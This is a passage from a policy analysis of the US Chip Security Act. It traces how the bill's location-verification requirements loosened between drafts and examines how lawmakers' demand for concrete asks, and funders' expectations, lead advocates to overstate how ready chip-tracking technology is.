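The act fits Kingdon's account fairly well, because the proposal existed before the problem became more vivid. IAPS had published its study of location verification in 2024, a year before the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of Super Micro was indicted. The indictment had made the effort more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

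The day before the committee met, the advocacy group FDD Action sent members a short briefing, *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, and Other Measures* (2026). The group cited press reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on smuggled Nvidia chips and that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China in three months. It argued that BIS couldn't keep up with diversion on that scale without technological help. The briefing gave lawmakers good reasons to want location verification before they voted, but no evidence that it works.

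The committee approved the bill without reported opposition, but accounts of the vote differ. Rep. Bill Huizenga's office reported a 42-0 vote in *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gave the same count, which may have come from Huizenga. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, which has no tally. Both accounts could be right, because a committee can approve a bill by voice and take a recorded vote later the same day.

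In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) relayed reports that senators would add the act to the defence bill along with two other measures. Banks's AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Political support grew over the autumn, and Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a bipartisan "eruption" of anti-Nvidia feeling in Congress.

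Tom Cotton's companion bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Chip Security Act*, had gone to the Banking Committee, whose chair, Tim Scott, had not publicly taken a side. Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. On 3 December 2026 Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shortly afterwards, at a televised hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

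By 7 December Congress had not passed the package. EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026) reported that Scott was confident the three bills could pass that month. Banks told a defence conference that the hearing had "made the case about why we have to pass that legislation now", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks also cited a poll published on the day of the hearing, in which 57% supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. The question was about sales, so the result shows little about support for tracking.

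### How the text changed

The bill's requirements became looser as it gathered support. Readers can compare AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the bill as introduced, with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the text that Huizenga filed as an amendment a year later.

| Provision | May 2025 | June 2026 | When the change appeared |
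|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | July 2025 draft |
| Ways to comply | A software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that implements location verification | Options include on-site audits, attestations and pings | July 2025 draft |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | A rule within one year that "may" require them | One year in July 2025, "may" by June 2026 |
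| Later, stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" require any it finds appropriate | Commerce "may" require them | By March 2026 |
| Link to Commerce's own findings | None for the first requirement | The requirement applies only as far as it fits Commerce's recommendations | By June 2026 |

Every version of the bill says the first requirement must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, which leaves Commerce to decide what is ready. If it found that pings weren't good enough by then, it could still require inspections. The original version also allowed this, since its definition covered physical mechanisms, but it said that chips must be "outfitted" with location verification before export, a word that doesn't fit inspections well. The July 2025 draft changed the wording to "secured by".

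The phrase also ties the test to a single date. A technique that matures six months after enactment would arguably not count towards the first requirement, though Commerce could add it later. So anyone who wants pings in the first rule has a reason to persuade Commerce that they are feasible before the law takes effect.

Some laws do the opposite and set a target that existing technology can't meet. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years, though the industry did not yet have a practical way to do it. Regulators and Congress later postponed the deadlines, but carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975. Supporters of such a law can openly say that the technology isn't ready, because the law is meant to make somebody build it.

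The move from "shall" to "may" affects mechanisms that are further from working. Under the original text, Commerce had a year to study additions such as checks on what a chip is computing and ways to alter the functions of smuggled chips. It then had up to two years to require any it judged appropriate. The 2026 amendment drops both examples, gives Commerce two years for the study, and lets it require nothing afterwards. It also states that nothing in the law directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware.

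Rehman (2026) estimates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that if the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce required them at all, might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment.

### Who loosened it

Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the SIA, lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, given Nvidia's success against the GAIN AI Act, but the SIA's public campaign is an unlikely cause. The one-year deadline already appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up replacement text dated 15 July 2025, and the SIA did not issue its statement opposing the bill until 3 March 2026. Chip companies could have asked for more time in private before July, and a public statement is often the last step in a lobbying effort.

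When the committee approved the bill, Huizenga said it had benefited from "both the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). He didn't say which of the changes came from the administration and which from industry, and the drafts don't show who requested them.

The exemption for companies that manufacture chips designed by others probably came from industry, since it helps contract manufacturers. The requirement to consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy looks like the administration's work. The deadline could have come from either, because chip companies and the officials who have to write the regulations would both want more time. Under the June 2026 text, the paperwork would take about a year. Commerce would have 210 days to report its recommendations to Congress,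 another 60 to publish proposed regulations, and about 95 more to hear from the public and issue a final rule. A 180-day limit would have expired before the first of those steps was due, even if every chip had been able to answer a ping on the first day.

The best-supported answer is that the sponsors loosened the deadline within two months of introducing the bill, for reasons nobody has made public, and that industry and the administration influenced the later text.

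### What the window did to the claims

The sponsors risked very little by sounding confident when they introduced the bill. A member of Congress can introduce a bill with a 180-day deadline without anyone's permission, and journalists can easily quote a firm statement that the technology exists. The sponsors had to bargain later, when they needed the support of a committee, the administration and eventually Scott. They could have treated doubts about the technology as a reason to wait, but the drafters responded to those doubts by adding extra ways to comply, a feasibility study and a waiver for cases where the rules put too great a burden on US competitiveness.

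That weakens the idea that a proposal has to look finished to pass during a short legislative window. The text that reached the defence bill negotiations would work even if ping-based verification proved disappointing. Supporters could have accurately described it as a bill to find out which checks work and then require them. But we can't know whether that description would have won as many votes, and some members may have backed the flexible text because they believed the confident claims.

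Claims about the measures stayed just as strong while the bill's requirements loosened. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund called location verification "proven" after the July 2025 draft had doubled the deadline and listed audits as an alternative. FDD Action wrote in its briefing that the bill would require chips to have location verification mechanisms before export, without mentioning that an audit could be enough. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, as wanting every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". On 7 December Scott proposed tracking equipment on chips that would help show which companies were using them. A timed ping can't identify a chip's user, and the June 2026 amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require new hardware for locating chips. Scott may have been describing an extra measure he wanted, but a viewer could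 easily have thought he was describing the bill.

Short summaries probably explain much of this. "Tagged" fits into a television interview more easily than "secured by a mechanism that Commerce finds feasible". The risk is that members vote for a tracking system and Commerce delivers a programme of periodic audits, without either breaking the law.

### Will the chance to govern chips disappear?

Some of the urgency comes from the chip industry rather than the congressional calendar. Ansari argues that governments have limited time to act because hardware governance depends on chipmaking staying as concentrated as it is now. Once buyers can get comparable chips from suppliers outside those governments' reach, a rule that applies to Nvidia will cover fewer of the relevant chips and drive customers away from Nvidia.

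The Chip Security Act provides for this possibility. Commerce would assess every year how competitive foreign chips are, and could waive the requirements, subject to several conditions, if there were enough foreign chips outside the rules.

It is unclear how soon the period will end. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by FDD Action, estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If McGuire is right, the American advantage was growing while advocates were warning that it might not last. But his comparison covers only the best individual chips, and a country can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

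Even if the period is short, that affects when work has to start, and has no bearing on how far the work has got. If the chance to govern chips ends in year C, a mechanism takes D years to develop and its chips take R years to spread through the world's data centres, then the latest useful starting date S is

S = C − D − R

Ansari cites an estimate for on-chip metering that puts D at 18 months to 4 years and R at 4 years. If the chance ends at the start of 2035, work has to begin between the start of 2027 and the middle of 2029. If it ends at the start of 2030, work should have begun by mid-2024 at the latest, and metering is already too late to cover most chips. Software location checks have a D of about a year, and their R is small because a firmware update can reach chips customers have already installed.

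Overstating readiness is also a poor way to express this kind of urgency, because in the formula a smaller D allows a later start. An advocate who says that metering is nearly ready implies a small D, and a lawmaker who believes it could reasonably put off paying for the research. An honest estimate of D would be larger, which makes a stronger case for starting now.

### What if powerful AI is close?

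Many people who work on AI governance think AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe may be only a few years away. Rehman, one of them, writes about waiting until December 2027 for basic chip checks: "I don't know if we'd survive." For someone with that view, a four-year schedule for stronger mechanisms could be worthless.

Rehman treats the legal deadlines as upper limits and wants citizens to press Commerce to beat them, a response that doesn't depend on calling anything ready. In the same post, Rehman asks for inspections at random times or very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment off-site first. That improvement needs inspectors and legal authority but no new technology.

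In the formula, people who believe in short timelines set C at the arrival of powerful AI. If that is three years away, no realistic effort could put metering into most of the world's chips in time. They therefore have reason to favour tools that already exist, such as inspections and cloud records, as well as location software that might be working within a year or so. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2040 has far more reason to invest in metering.

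Urgency could make a mechanism ready sooner in one way. A government that believed the danger was close might spend much more and remove obstacles, which would shorten D. Scher and Thiergart's estimate for ping-based verification under a treaty already assumes such an effort. An advocate can fairly say that a mechanism could be ready by a certain date if the government treats it as an emergency, but the claim is much harder to defend without that condition.

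Urgency can also justify deploying something before testing is finished, depending mostly on how much harm a failure would do. A faulty location check would give BIS a false lead or miss smuggled chips, most of which BIS would have missed anyway, but a faulty off-switch could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers in a friendly country. An advocate who thinks time is short has a good argument for trying the location check now, with its faults stated, and spending the next few years finding out whether anyone can build a safe off-switch.

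## Why lawmakers' demand for concrete asks hides uncertainty

The defence bill puts pressure on advocates for a few months each year. Congressional staff put a different kind of pressure on them all year, because they want something they can use. A policy ask is a specific action that an advocate requests of a lawmaker or official. The easiest kind to use is a drafted provision that names an agency, a date and a sum of money, which a staff member can send to a colleague the same afternoon. If the advocate brings a survey of six options instead, the staff member has to choose one, and somebody still has to write the provision.

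Wanting a draft is reasonable. But the details that make a proposal usable also make it look finished, even when the engineering is not.

### What congressional staff do with research

Sheril Kirshenbaum began as a fisheries biologist, then took a job in the Senate, where being the office's "science person" meant covering everything from clean energy to toxic waste sites. Kirshenbaum later interviewed 30 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants about where they get scientific information, and described the results in *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). One assistant complained that visitors announced crises all day and that 95% of the time they weren't telling the truth. Nearly all the staff put guidance from party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists ahead of expertise from universities, think tanks and non-profits,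 and none would call a scientist first with a question about science.

Thirty interviews can't show how common these habits are, but they suggest that think tanks have less access to lawmakers than industry does. Nvidia's lobbyists can build relationships over years, while a researcher may get one short meeting. Leaving behind a usable draft is one way for the researcher to have influence after that meeting.

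A larger study, *Science communication in Congress* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2023), examined what staff want science for by interviewing 58 staff members who handled energy, natural resources and science. "Strategic" use supports a position the office already holds, while "substantive" use helps the office reach one. According to Faunalytics' summary of the study, *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, staff use was strategic 73% of the time and substantive 19%. The researchers also surveyed 68 scientists and engineers on fellowships in Congress and found nearly the same split, 68% and 18%. They had expected more substantive use among the fellows. In *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (2024), they attribute the similarity to the structure and culture of Congress.

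An office that already supports the Chip Security Act is therefore likely to want reasons to believe location checks work, and a balanced review of the options isn't a good place to find them. Undecided offices would find a review more useful but have less time to read it. Among staff who used science substantively, 94% said they didn't have enough time, compared with 67% of those who used it strategically.

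Staff also worried about whom to believe. About three-quarters named perceived bias in their sources as a barrier, roughly as many as named the complexity of the science. Only 30% of the fellows cited inconclusive evidence, while 58% said other considerations outweighed the science. These answers don't suggest that uncertainty is what puts readers off. An advocate who cuts the caveats to save time may also cut what would have shown a wary reader that the advocate was honest.

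The study covered some of the most polarised subjects in Congress, so strategic use may be less dominant in chip policy, where the parties often agree. Some staff are also better able than others to check a technical claim. Harvard's Belfer Center found through interviews and a survey that Congress often uses committee staff to evaluate technical information. A member's own staff might therefore accept an overconfident ask, leaving committee staff to be the first to question it closely.

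### What national security officials find useful

Executive branch officials would have to run any location scheme. The best-known evidence on what such officials want from research is *2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch, 2013). Avey and Desch tried to contact 915 people who had held senior national security posts under George H.W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush, and 234 completed the survey. One question asked how useful different kinds of social science research were to policymakers.

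| Kind of research | Officials who called it "very useful" |
|---|---|
| Area studies | 66% |
| Contemporary case studies | 60% |
| Historical case studies | 54% |
| Policy analysis | 53% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% |
| Operations research | 16% |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% |
| Formal models | 4% |

The officials preferred research on particular places and decisions over research on general patterns. Some were also short of time. When Avey and Desch asked for an example of research that would not be useful, one official answered, "Any research papers that exceed 10-15 pages."

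These findings don't show that policymakers prefer certainty, since the survey had no question about that and a case study can include many doubts. The findings also may not apply to chip policy, because the questions were about international relations research and the respondents were current or former officials, not congressional staff. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* adds that they were mostly senior people from the Defense Department, although junior officials often do the reading.

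One of the survey's findings suggests that caveats might help. Avey and Desch, quoted in LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014), concluded that the gap between what scholars produce and what policymakers need tends to be wider for more educated policymakers. They thought this fitted the idea that people who know advanced techniques well also know the limits of those techniques. An official who understands network timing may therefore be harder to impress with an unqualified claim about pings.

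A later survey, *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023), covered think tanks directly. Of the 3,579 security, trade and development officials contacted, only 291 (8%) responded, so the figures are a rough guide at best. Among those who answered the question, 88% thought think-tank researchers should contribute through publications and 72% through public advocacy, but only 33% through lobbying Congress.

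### Green-Lowe's case for drafting

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that lobbied Congress on AI safety. In 2025 he argued that many good proposals for governing AI were "orphaned", meaning that nobody was showing them to people who could adopt them. By his count, the United States had about 203 full-time researchers in AI governance and only 56 advocates. The figures are approximate because he sorted people by job title and public profile. He also had a stake in the conclusion because his group was short of funds.

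He proposed that researchers draft the bill, contract or treaty themselves. Failing that, they should write a paper specific enough for someone else to draft from, choosing the option they think best and supplying well-justified numbers, named agencies and mechanisms. A useful bill can be three pages long, and Congress has its own lawyers to fix the formatting. He argued that politicians are so busy that comparing alternatives takes time away from winning votes for a bill that already exists.

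Green-Lowe used chip registration to illustrate the difference between vague and concrete papers. A vague paper suggests that chip owners might have to tell the government where their most advanced chips are. A concrete one has the Department of Energy use three full-time agents to collect and study yearly reports on the location of every A100 and H100.

The second version is easier to act on and easier to criticise. Three agents working 1,800 hours a year each have a total of 5,400 hours. If 1,000 owners file reports, the agents can spend more than five hours on each. If 20,000 do, they have about 16 minutes for each, which isn't long enough to investigate anything. The list of chips would also have gone out of date quickly, because it omits Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Green-Lowe meant the sentence only as an illustration, but nobody could have done this arithmetic on the vague version,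 which is a strong argument for his approach.

He also argued from experience. When the Center presented its model legislation, people kept asking which Cabinet department would run the proposed new office. The staff studied the organisation charts of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within Commerce. They learned that NIST doesn't regulate and did not want to host any enforcement. The Center concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024. A literature review would probably have missed the problem, since academic papers seldom discuss NIST's preferences.

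So drafting can reveal uncertainty, provided the drafter reports it. It works best on questions that someone at an agency can answer. It can't show whether a smuggler could extract a chip's secret key, because someone has to test that by attacking a chip.

Drafters can also miss engineering estimates that already exist. Green-Lowe wrote that he knew of no paper with concrete estimates of the time and cost of chip features. But in 2024 IAPS had published a cost estimate for location checks, and Aarne, Fist and Withers had published a timetable for on-chip mechanisms. If the head of a group that lobbied on the subject hadn't seen them, that supports his point that research fails to reach advocates.

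### Why numbers look like engineering

Administrative details such as a deadline, a budget and a responsible agency can easily lead a busy reader to think the engineering is settled, because people don't usually set a delivery date for something nobody knows how to build.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost the government. Its *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need ten full-time employees for the extra work, costing an average of $240,000 each a year and $12 million in total through 2031. Yet the same document described the bill's mechanisms as "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers". CBO could give precise figures without knowing which of these BIS would choose because it was estimating the cost of office work, such as writing regulations, processing licences and preparing reports.

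CBO did its job properly, but its $12 million estimate is not the price of a location verification system. A global network of landmark servers could cost more than that in a single year, at the top of the range given earlier. CBO also left out exporters' costs of meeting new licence conditions, because the law on unfunded mandates doesn't count those conditions as mandates. A lawmaker who heard only "ten people and $12 million" could reasonably assume that the design was finished and its cost known.

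A number can also stay in use after the original reason for it no longer applies. Green-Lowe gave the example of computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to ban lethal autonomous weapons lighter than 400 grams. Green-Lowe thought the threshold came from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which dealt with exploding musket balls, although it sounds like the result of a calculation about small drones. He asked researchers to find a better-justified threshold.

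Green-Lowe wrote that the Center had "sincerely endorsed" the Chip Security Act, and in the same sentence that it was "not totally clear how the location verification would work". These positions are consistent, because a group can support a bill's aim and trust Commerce to work out the method, and the bill's text left room for this. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, listed export certificates, check-ins with a server and authentication software as possible mechanisms.

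A list of endorsements leaves out such doubts. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which calls the technology proven, endorsed the same bill. A list of the bill's supporters would include both groups, with no sign that one of them was unsure how the central mechanism would work. Green-Lowe stated his doubt openly, but in an essay for other people in AI governance, so it doesn't show what his own group told congressional offices.

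### One proposal written two ways

A proposal can be just as concrete without claiming more than its author knows. Suppose a think tank begins with this:

> The government should explore ways of checking where exported AI chips end up.

Nobody could disagree with that, or do much with it. A confident rewriting might be:

> Congress should direct BIS to require ping-based location verification on every exported AI chip within 180 days. BIS should hire ten people to run the programme, at a cost of $12 million over five years. The technology already works and will stop smuggling to China.

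A second rewriting keeps the agency, the money and the dates, and adds a test and a fallback:

> Congress should give BIS $2 million for a six-month trial of ping-based location verification on 500 exported chips at 50 sites, starting within 90 days. One year after enactment, BIS should require pings on every exported AI chip if the trial produces no false alarms and a hired team of attackers cannot fake a chip's location for less than $5,000 per chip. If pings fail either test, BIS should require surprise inspections by accredited auditors instead. It should start accrediting auditors immediately.

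The numbers are illustrative, but most of them have reasons that a critic can check. If each chip reports once a month, 500 chips produce 3,000 reports in six months. If a correctly located chip triggers a false alarm with probability p, the chance of getting through the trial without one is

(1 − p)^3000

If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean trial is about 5%, so a clean trial would be good evidence that the true rate is lower. BIS might still want a stricter standard for a programme covering millions of chips. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean reports. The calculation also assumes that reports fail independently, but chips in one building share a network connection and may all fail together, which is why the trial uses 50 sites.

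The drafter would also have to define a false alarm. The unsigned technical brief that builds on the IAPS study offers a sensible rule. Each landmark pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply, and the system flags a chip only when suspicious readings persist for hours or days. The brief opens confidently, but much later it acknowledges that the scheme's accuracy in permitted countries "requires empirical validation", some of which the trial would provide.

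The $5,000 threshold is more of a judgement. In its endorsement, the Action Fund estimates that smugglers diverted 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. An extra $5,000 would add about 10% to 14% to the value of each chip, which might deter a small dealer but not a government. The $2 million is the least certain figure. Ten landmark servers at $25,000 each would take $250,000 of it for a year, and the rest is a guess at what the attackers and BIS staff would cost.

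A fallback needs the same scrutiny as the main proposal. The idea of using auditors comes from *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, in which Grunewald and a co-author proposed that importers of certain goods hire independent, for-profit firms to look for diversion, under BIS supervision. If BIS waited for pings to fail before setting up an accreditation system, it would reach the end of the year with nothing to require, so the ask is for BIS to begin at once. Writing the fallback down exposes this problem, much as drafting led the Center for AI Policy to discover what NIST wanted.

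The conditional version is more concrete than the confident one. It contains more dates, sums and duties, and it specifies what BIS should do if the technology underperforms, which the confident version leaves open. Deleting the claim about stopping smuggling wouldn't fully fix the confident version, because its 180-day mandate would still depend on pings working.

An ask that includes its uncertainty is longer, but an advocate with ten seconds can still say, "Require location pings in a year if they pass a public test, and surprise inspections if they don't."

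Parts of this approach are already in the bill. The U.S. House amendment calls for an assessment before the first rule and a later study of what it would cost to defeat a mechanism at scale. Neither study sets a standard that a mechanism must meet, so Commerce could find that pings are cheap to fake and still decide that they are good enough.

### A practical guide that keeps its qualifications

Policy organisations sometimes publish concrete advice with the doubts left in. Avellar and Grunewald's guide to verifying chip exports, which IAPS published in 2026, is written for policymakers who want something to implement. The 2024 IAPS study used only the phrase "in the near future", but Avellar and Grunewald define "near-term" as implementable in approximately one year, so a reader can later check whether they were right.

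They also explain what each method is bad at.

| Method | What it offers | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Effective checks on high-risk exports | Too much labour and money for routine use |
| Live or recorded video inspection | A cheaper look at the chips | Owners can stage the scene or generate it with AI |
| Ping-based verification | Frequent, cheap location checks | Little visibility while chips are in transit or storage |
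| Stronger checks on buyers | A way to find hidden owners before a sale | No monitoring after the sale |
| Comparing a buyer's stated use with public records | A test of whether the purchase fits the business | Shows what the buyer does for a living, not what the chip computes |

The limits in the table are Avellar and Grunewald's own, except the one in the last row, which follows from how the method works. They add that all these methods only detect violations, so BIS would still have to investigate and punish them. They argue that a check is worth having if it makes evasion expensive enough, and they don't promise that evasion is impossible.

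Their definition of "near-term" leaves out how long a method would keep working once smugglers began studying it. They estimate only that putting the method in place would take a year. An advocate could also quote the one-year figure without the table.

The guide still falls short of what Green-Lowe wanted, because it lists several methods and leaves the lawmaker to choose. But Avellar and Grunewald suggest a combination that a drafter could turn into a provision. BIS would use pings as the first check on exported chips, and a suspicious result would trigger a video inspection or a visit. A false alarm would then take up some of an inspector's time, but nobody would have to accuse a company of smuggling because its internet connection was slow.

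## What funders expect and how that shapes claims

Policy organisations have to persuade funders as well as lawmakers. Much of the philanthropic money for work on AI chips comes from a few funders who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe within years, and they want projects that could matter before then. This gives applicants a reason to describe a mechanism as nearly ready. Funders publish their criteria, but applications are mostly private, so it is hard to tell whether applicants exaggerate in response.

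### What applicants have to promise

Two funders have asked specifically for hardware proposals. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for technical research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) invited work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which put a secure processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. A broader *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accepted ideas on AI governance in general, including compute governance, until January 2026.

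| Funder | Wording that favours speed or policy effect | Wording that favours rigour |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | "solutions must be deployable in the next few years" | "Proposals should specify which class of adversaries they protect against" |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | "trading money for speed" | Funding for projects that "constructively challenge any assumptions" behind the design |
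| Coefficient Giving | Policies detailed enough to be "debated and implemented by policymakers" | Applicants should "demonstrate reasoning transparency", which means showing how confident they are and why |

Longview wanted mechanisms that someone could realistically implement within one to five years, and it preferred firmware updates and add-on hardware to new chip designs. Those preferences would steer researchers towards location checks and away from on-chip metering. They needn't lead researchers to exaggerate, because a funder that wants quick results can choose mature projects. The applicants tempted to exaggerate how soon their idea could be ready are mainly those whose preferred idea would take more than five years.

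Longview openly listed problems with the existing prototype for checking a chip's location. The prototype relied on the server's main processor being trustworthy, and researchers still had to assess whether an attacker could extract the key. Longview wanted a prototype accurate to roughly 100 to 500 km, with shorter delays, for example under 5 milliseconds. A signal in fibre could travel 1,000 km in that time, so if the limit covers the whole round trip, the chip must be within 500 km, the loosest accuracy Longview wanted. The same passage set the goal of a foundation for locating chips that "could immediately be deployed at scale". An applicant could quote that goal without the list of problems, but Longview published both, and also offered to pay teams to attack the mechanisms.

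The Survival and Flourishing Fund set a more demanding timetable. It wanted teams to bring components, which typically started at TRL 2 to 4, to TRL 6 or 7 within 12 months, with a possible bonus for finishing early. On Ansari's tiers, that could mean going from a design without a working prototype to the edge of "currently deployable". The fund expected to award the grants by the end of 2024. In 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip metering and hardware off-switches at TRL 2 to 3, although grantees may have made progress on other components or in private.

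Applicants didn't have to promise the whole system, since the fund would also pay for one component, a paper design or a critique. It wanted them to agree in advance what would count as finished, such as a prototype that met set criteria, with a published video and design files. That makes it harder to claim a bonus for unfinished work, but a video of a working device doesn't show that the device would survive an attack.

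The fund was also open about the result it hoped for, writing that a successful demonstration would help in "bolstering the belief that the successful implementation of AI governance is feasible". A team that finds the design unworkable has done useful research but has not produced that demonstration.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, mostly for people building the technology. Of this, $2.7 million came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Three companies were to receive about 74% of the total, and universities and a university-linked institute about 25%. The Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm later called location verification "proven", was to receive $22,000, about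 half of one percent. This round is therefore a poor explanation for the campaign's wording.

### What a grantee can show before the money runs out

The length of a grant may matter more than the wording of the call for proposals. Coefficient Giving usually starts new grantees with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then considers renewal "after we have more evidence of project success". Legislation often takes longer than that. A group that won a one-year grant when lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 could have pointed to a committee vote, but not an enacted law, when it applied for renewal.

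Such a group has to find other signs of success. The Center for AI Policy, the lobbying group that Jason Green-Lowe ran, had counted 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. Three congressional offices had accepted its edits to draft bills. A former staff member admitted that nobody really knew how much difference the work had made. The counts are reasonable evidence of effort and access, but they don't show whether what the group told those offices was accurate.

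Forecasts of readiness are especially hard to check in time. A two-year grant ends before anyone can check an applicant's prediction that a mechanism will be ready in three years. A funder could partly fix this by asking applicants for renewal how their earlier forecasts turned out. None of the three funders asked for this, although Coefficient does consider an applicant's track record.

Organisations that depend on the Survival and Flourishing Fund have even less security. For its 2026 rounds, with an estimated $20 million to $40 million to give, the fund made past grantees reapply and chose new evaluators. It required the evaluators only to skim each eligible application. An evaluator who skims may miss a condition stated in the fourth paragraph, so an applicant has a reason to put the most impressive claim first.

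Its method of combining the evaluators' views works partly the other way. The fund designed it to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, even if the others are not. The main track had six evaluators. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being excited by an unusual proposal, and they judged independently, the chance that at least one would be is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

This is only a rough illustration, because the evaluators talk to one another. But it applies equally to a plan to break location checks and a plan to deploy them, and a committee that needed broad agreement might reject both.

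### Does funding change what think tanks conclude?

Nobody appears to have tested whether funders' expectations shape the claims of AI policy organisations. The closest evidence is about corporate donations to non-profits in general. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and four other economists matched grants from large companies' foundations to the comments that companies and non-profits send to US agencies about proposed rules. Shortly after receiving a grant, a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor. Its comments were also more similar to the donor's than other non-profits' comments were.

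The timing suggests that money had some influence, but companies may also give to groups they expect to agree with them on a coming rule. A grant might pay for a comment the group already wanted to write. The economists compared the comments' wording but didn't judge their accuracy, so even a clear effect would not show that donors buy exaggeration.

Medicine has better evidence on exaggeration, because readers can compare a trial's data with its conclusions. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, reviewed studies of drug and device research. They found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions, and that those studies' conclusions matched their results less often. These findings are a closer guide to companies that sell location checks than to philanthropies that worry about AI, because the philanthropies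 do not profit from a chip mechanism as a drug company does from a drug.

One funder can also reach readers through several sources. Transformer quoted James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, as saying that Nvidia's chips already contain the key that location tracking needs. The article disclosed that the institute also funds Transformer's publisher, and the institute had put $1 million into the hardware round as well. Readers who see a researcher, a news outlet and an engineering project all treat hardware governance as feasible might count three independent opinions, even though all three share a funder.

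That doesn't make Petrie wrong. He relied on Nvidia's documentation, which anyone can check. Transformer also printed objections from the chip industry. It cautioned that the time needed in practice was unclear, then cited an IAPS estimate of as little as six months.

### Research, advocacy and the Center for AI Policy

If funders mainly wanted lawmakers to hear confident claims, they would probably pay for more advocates. Green-Lowe counted about 3.6 full-time US researchers in AI governance for every advocate. He left out his own ten staff and the 22 at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Counting his staff as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1, and counting Epoch's as researchers would raise it to about 4.0, so researchers would still outnumber advocates by more than three to one. His former colleague thought the true ratio was nearer five to one and estimated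 that advocacy received under 3% of all AI safety funding.

The imbalance weakens the idea that funders are paying for exaggerated claims, but it doesn't clear the researchers. They also make claims about readiness, and some of their confident sentences end up in campaign material. Tax law may explain part of the imbalance. US private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying, and donors generally can't deduct gifts to groups that exist mainly to lobby, so a foundation that admires an advocacy group could still find it easier to pay for a report.

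The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Green-Lowe had complained that most of the field's institutional donors turned it down. His former colleague blamed funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy and for preferring projects with immediate, concrete results. But the colleague also faulted the group for hiring too quickly, putting people in unsuitable jobs, and losing two founding team members after disagreements about direction. People who knew the funders told the colleague that these mistakes mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

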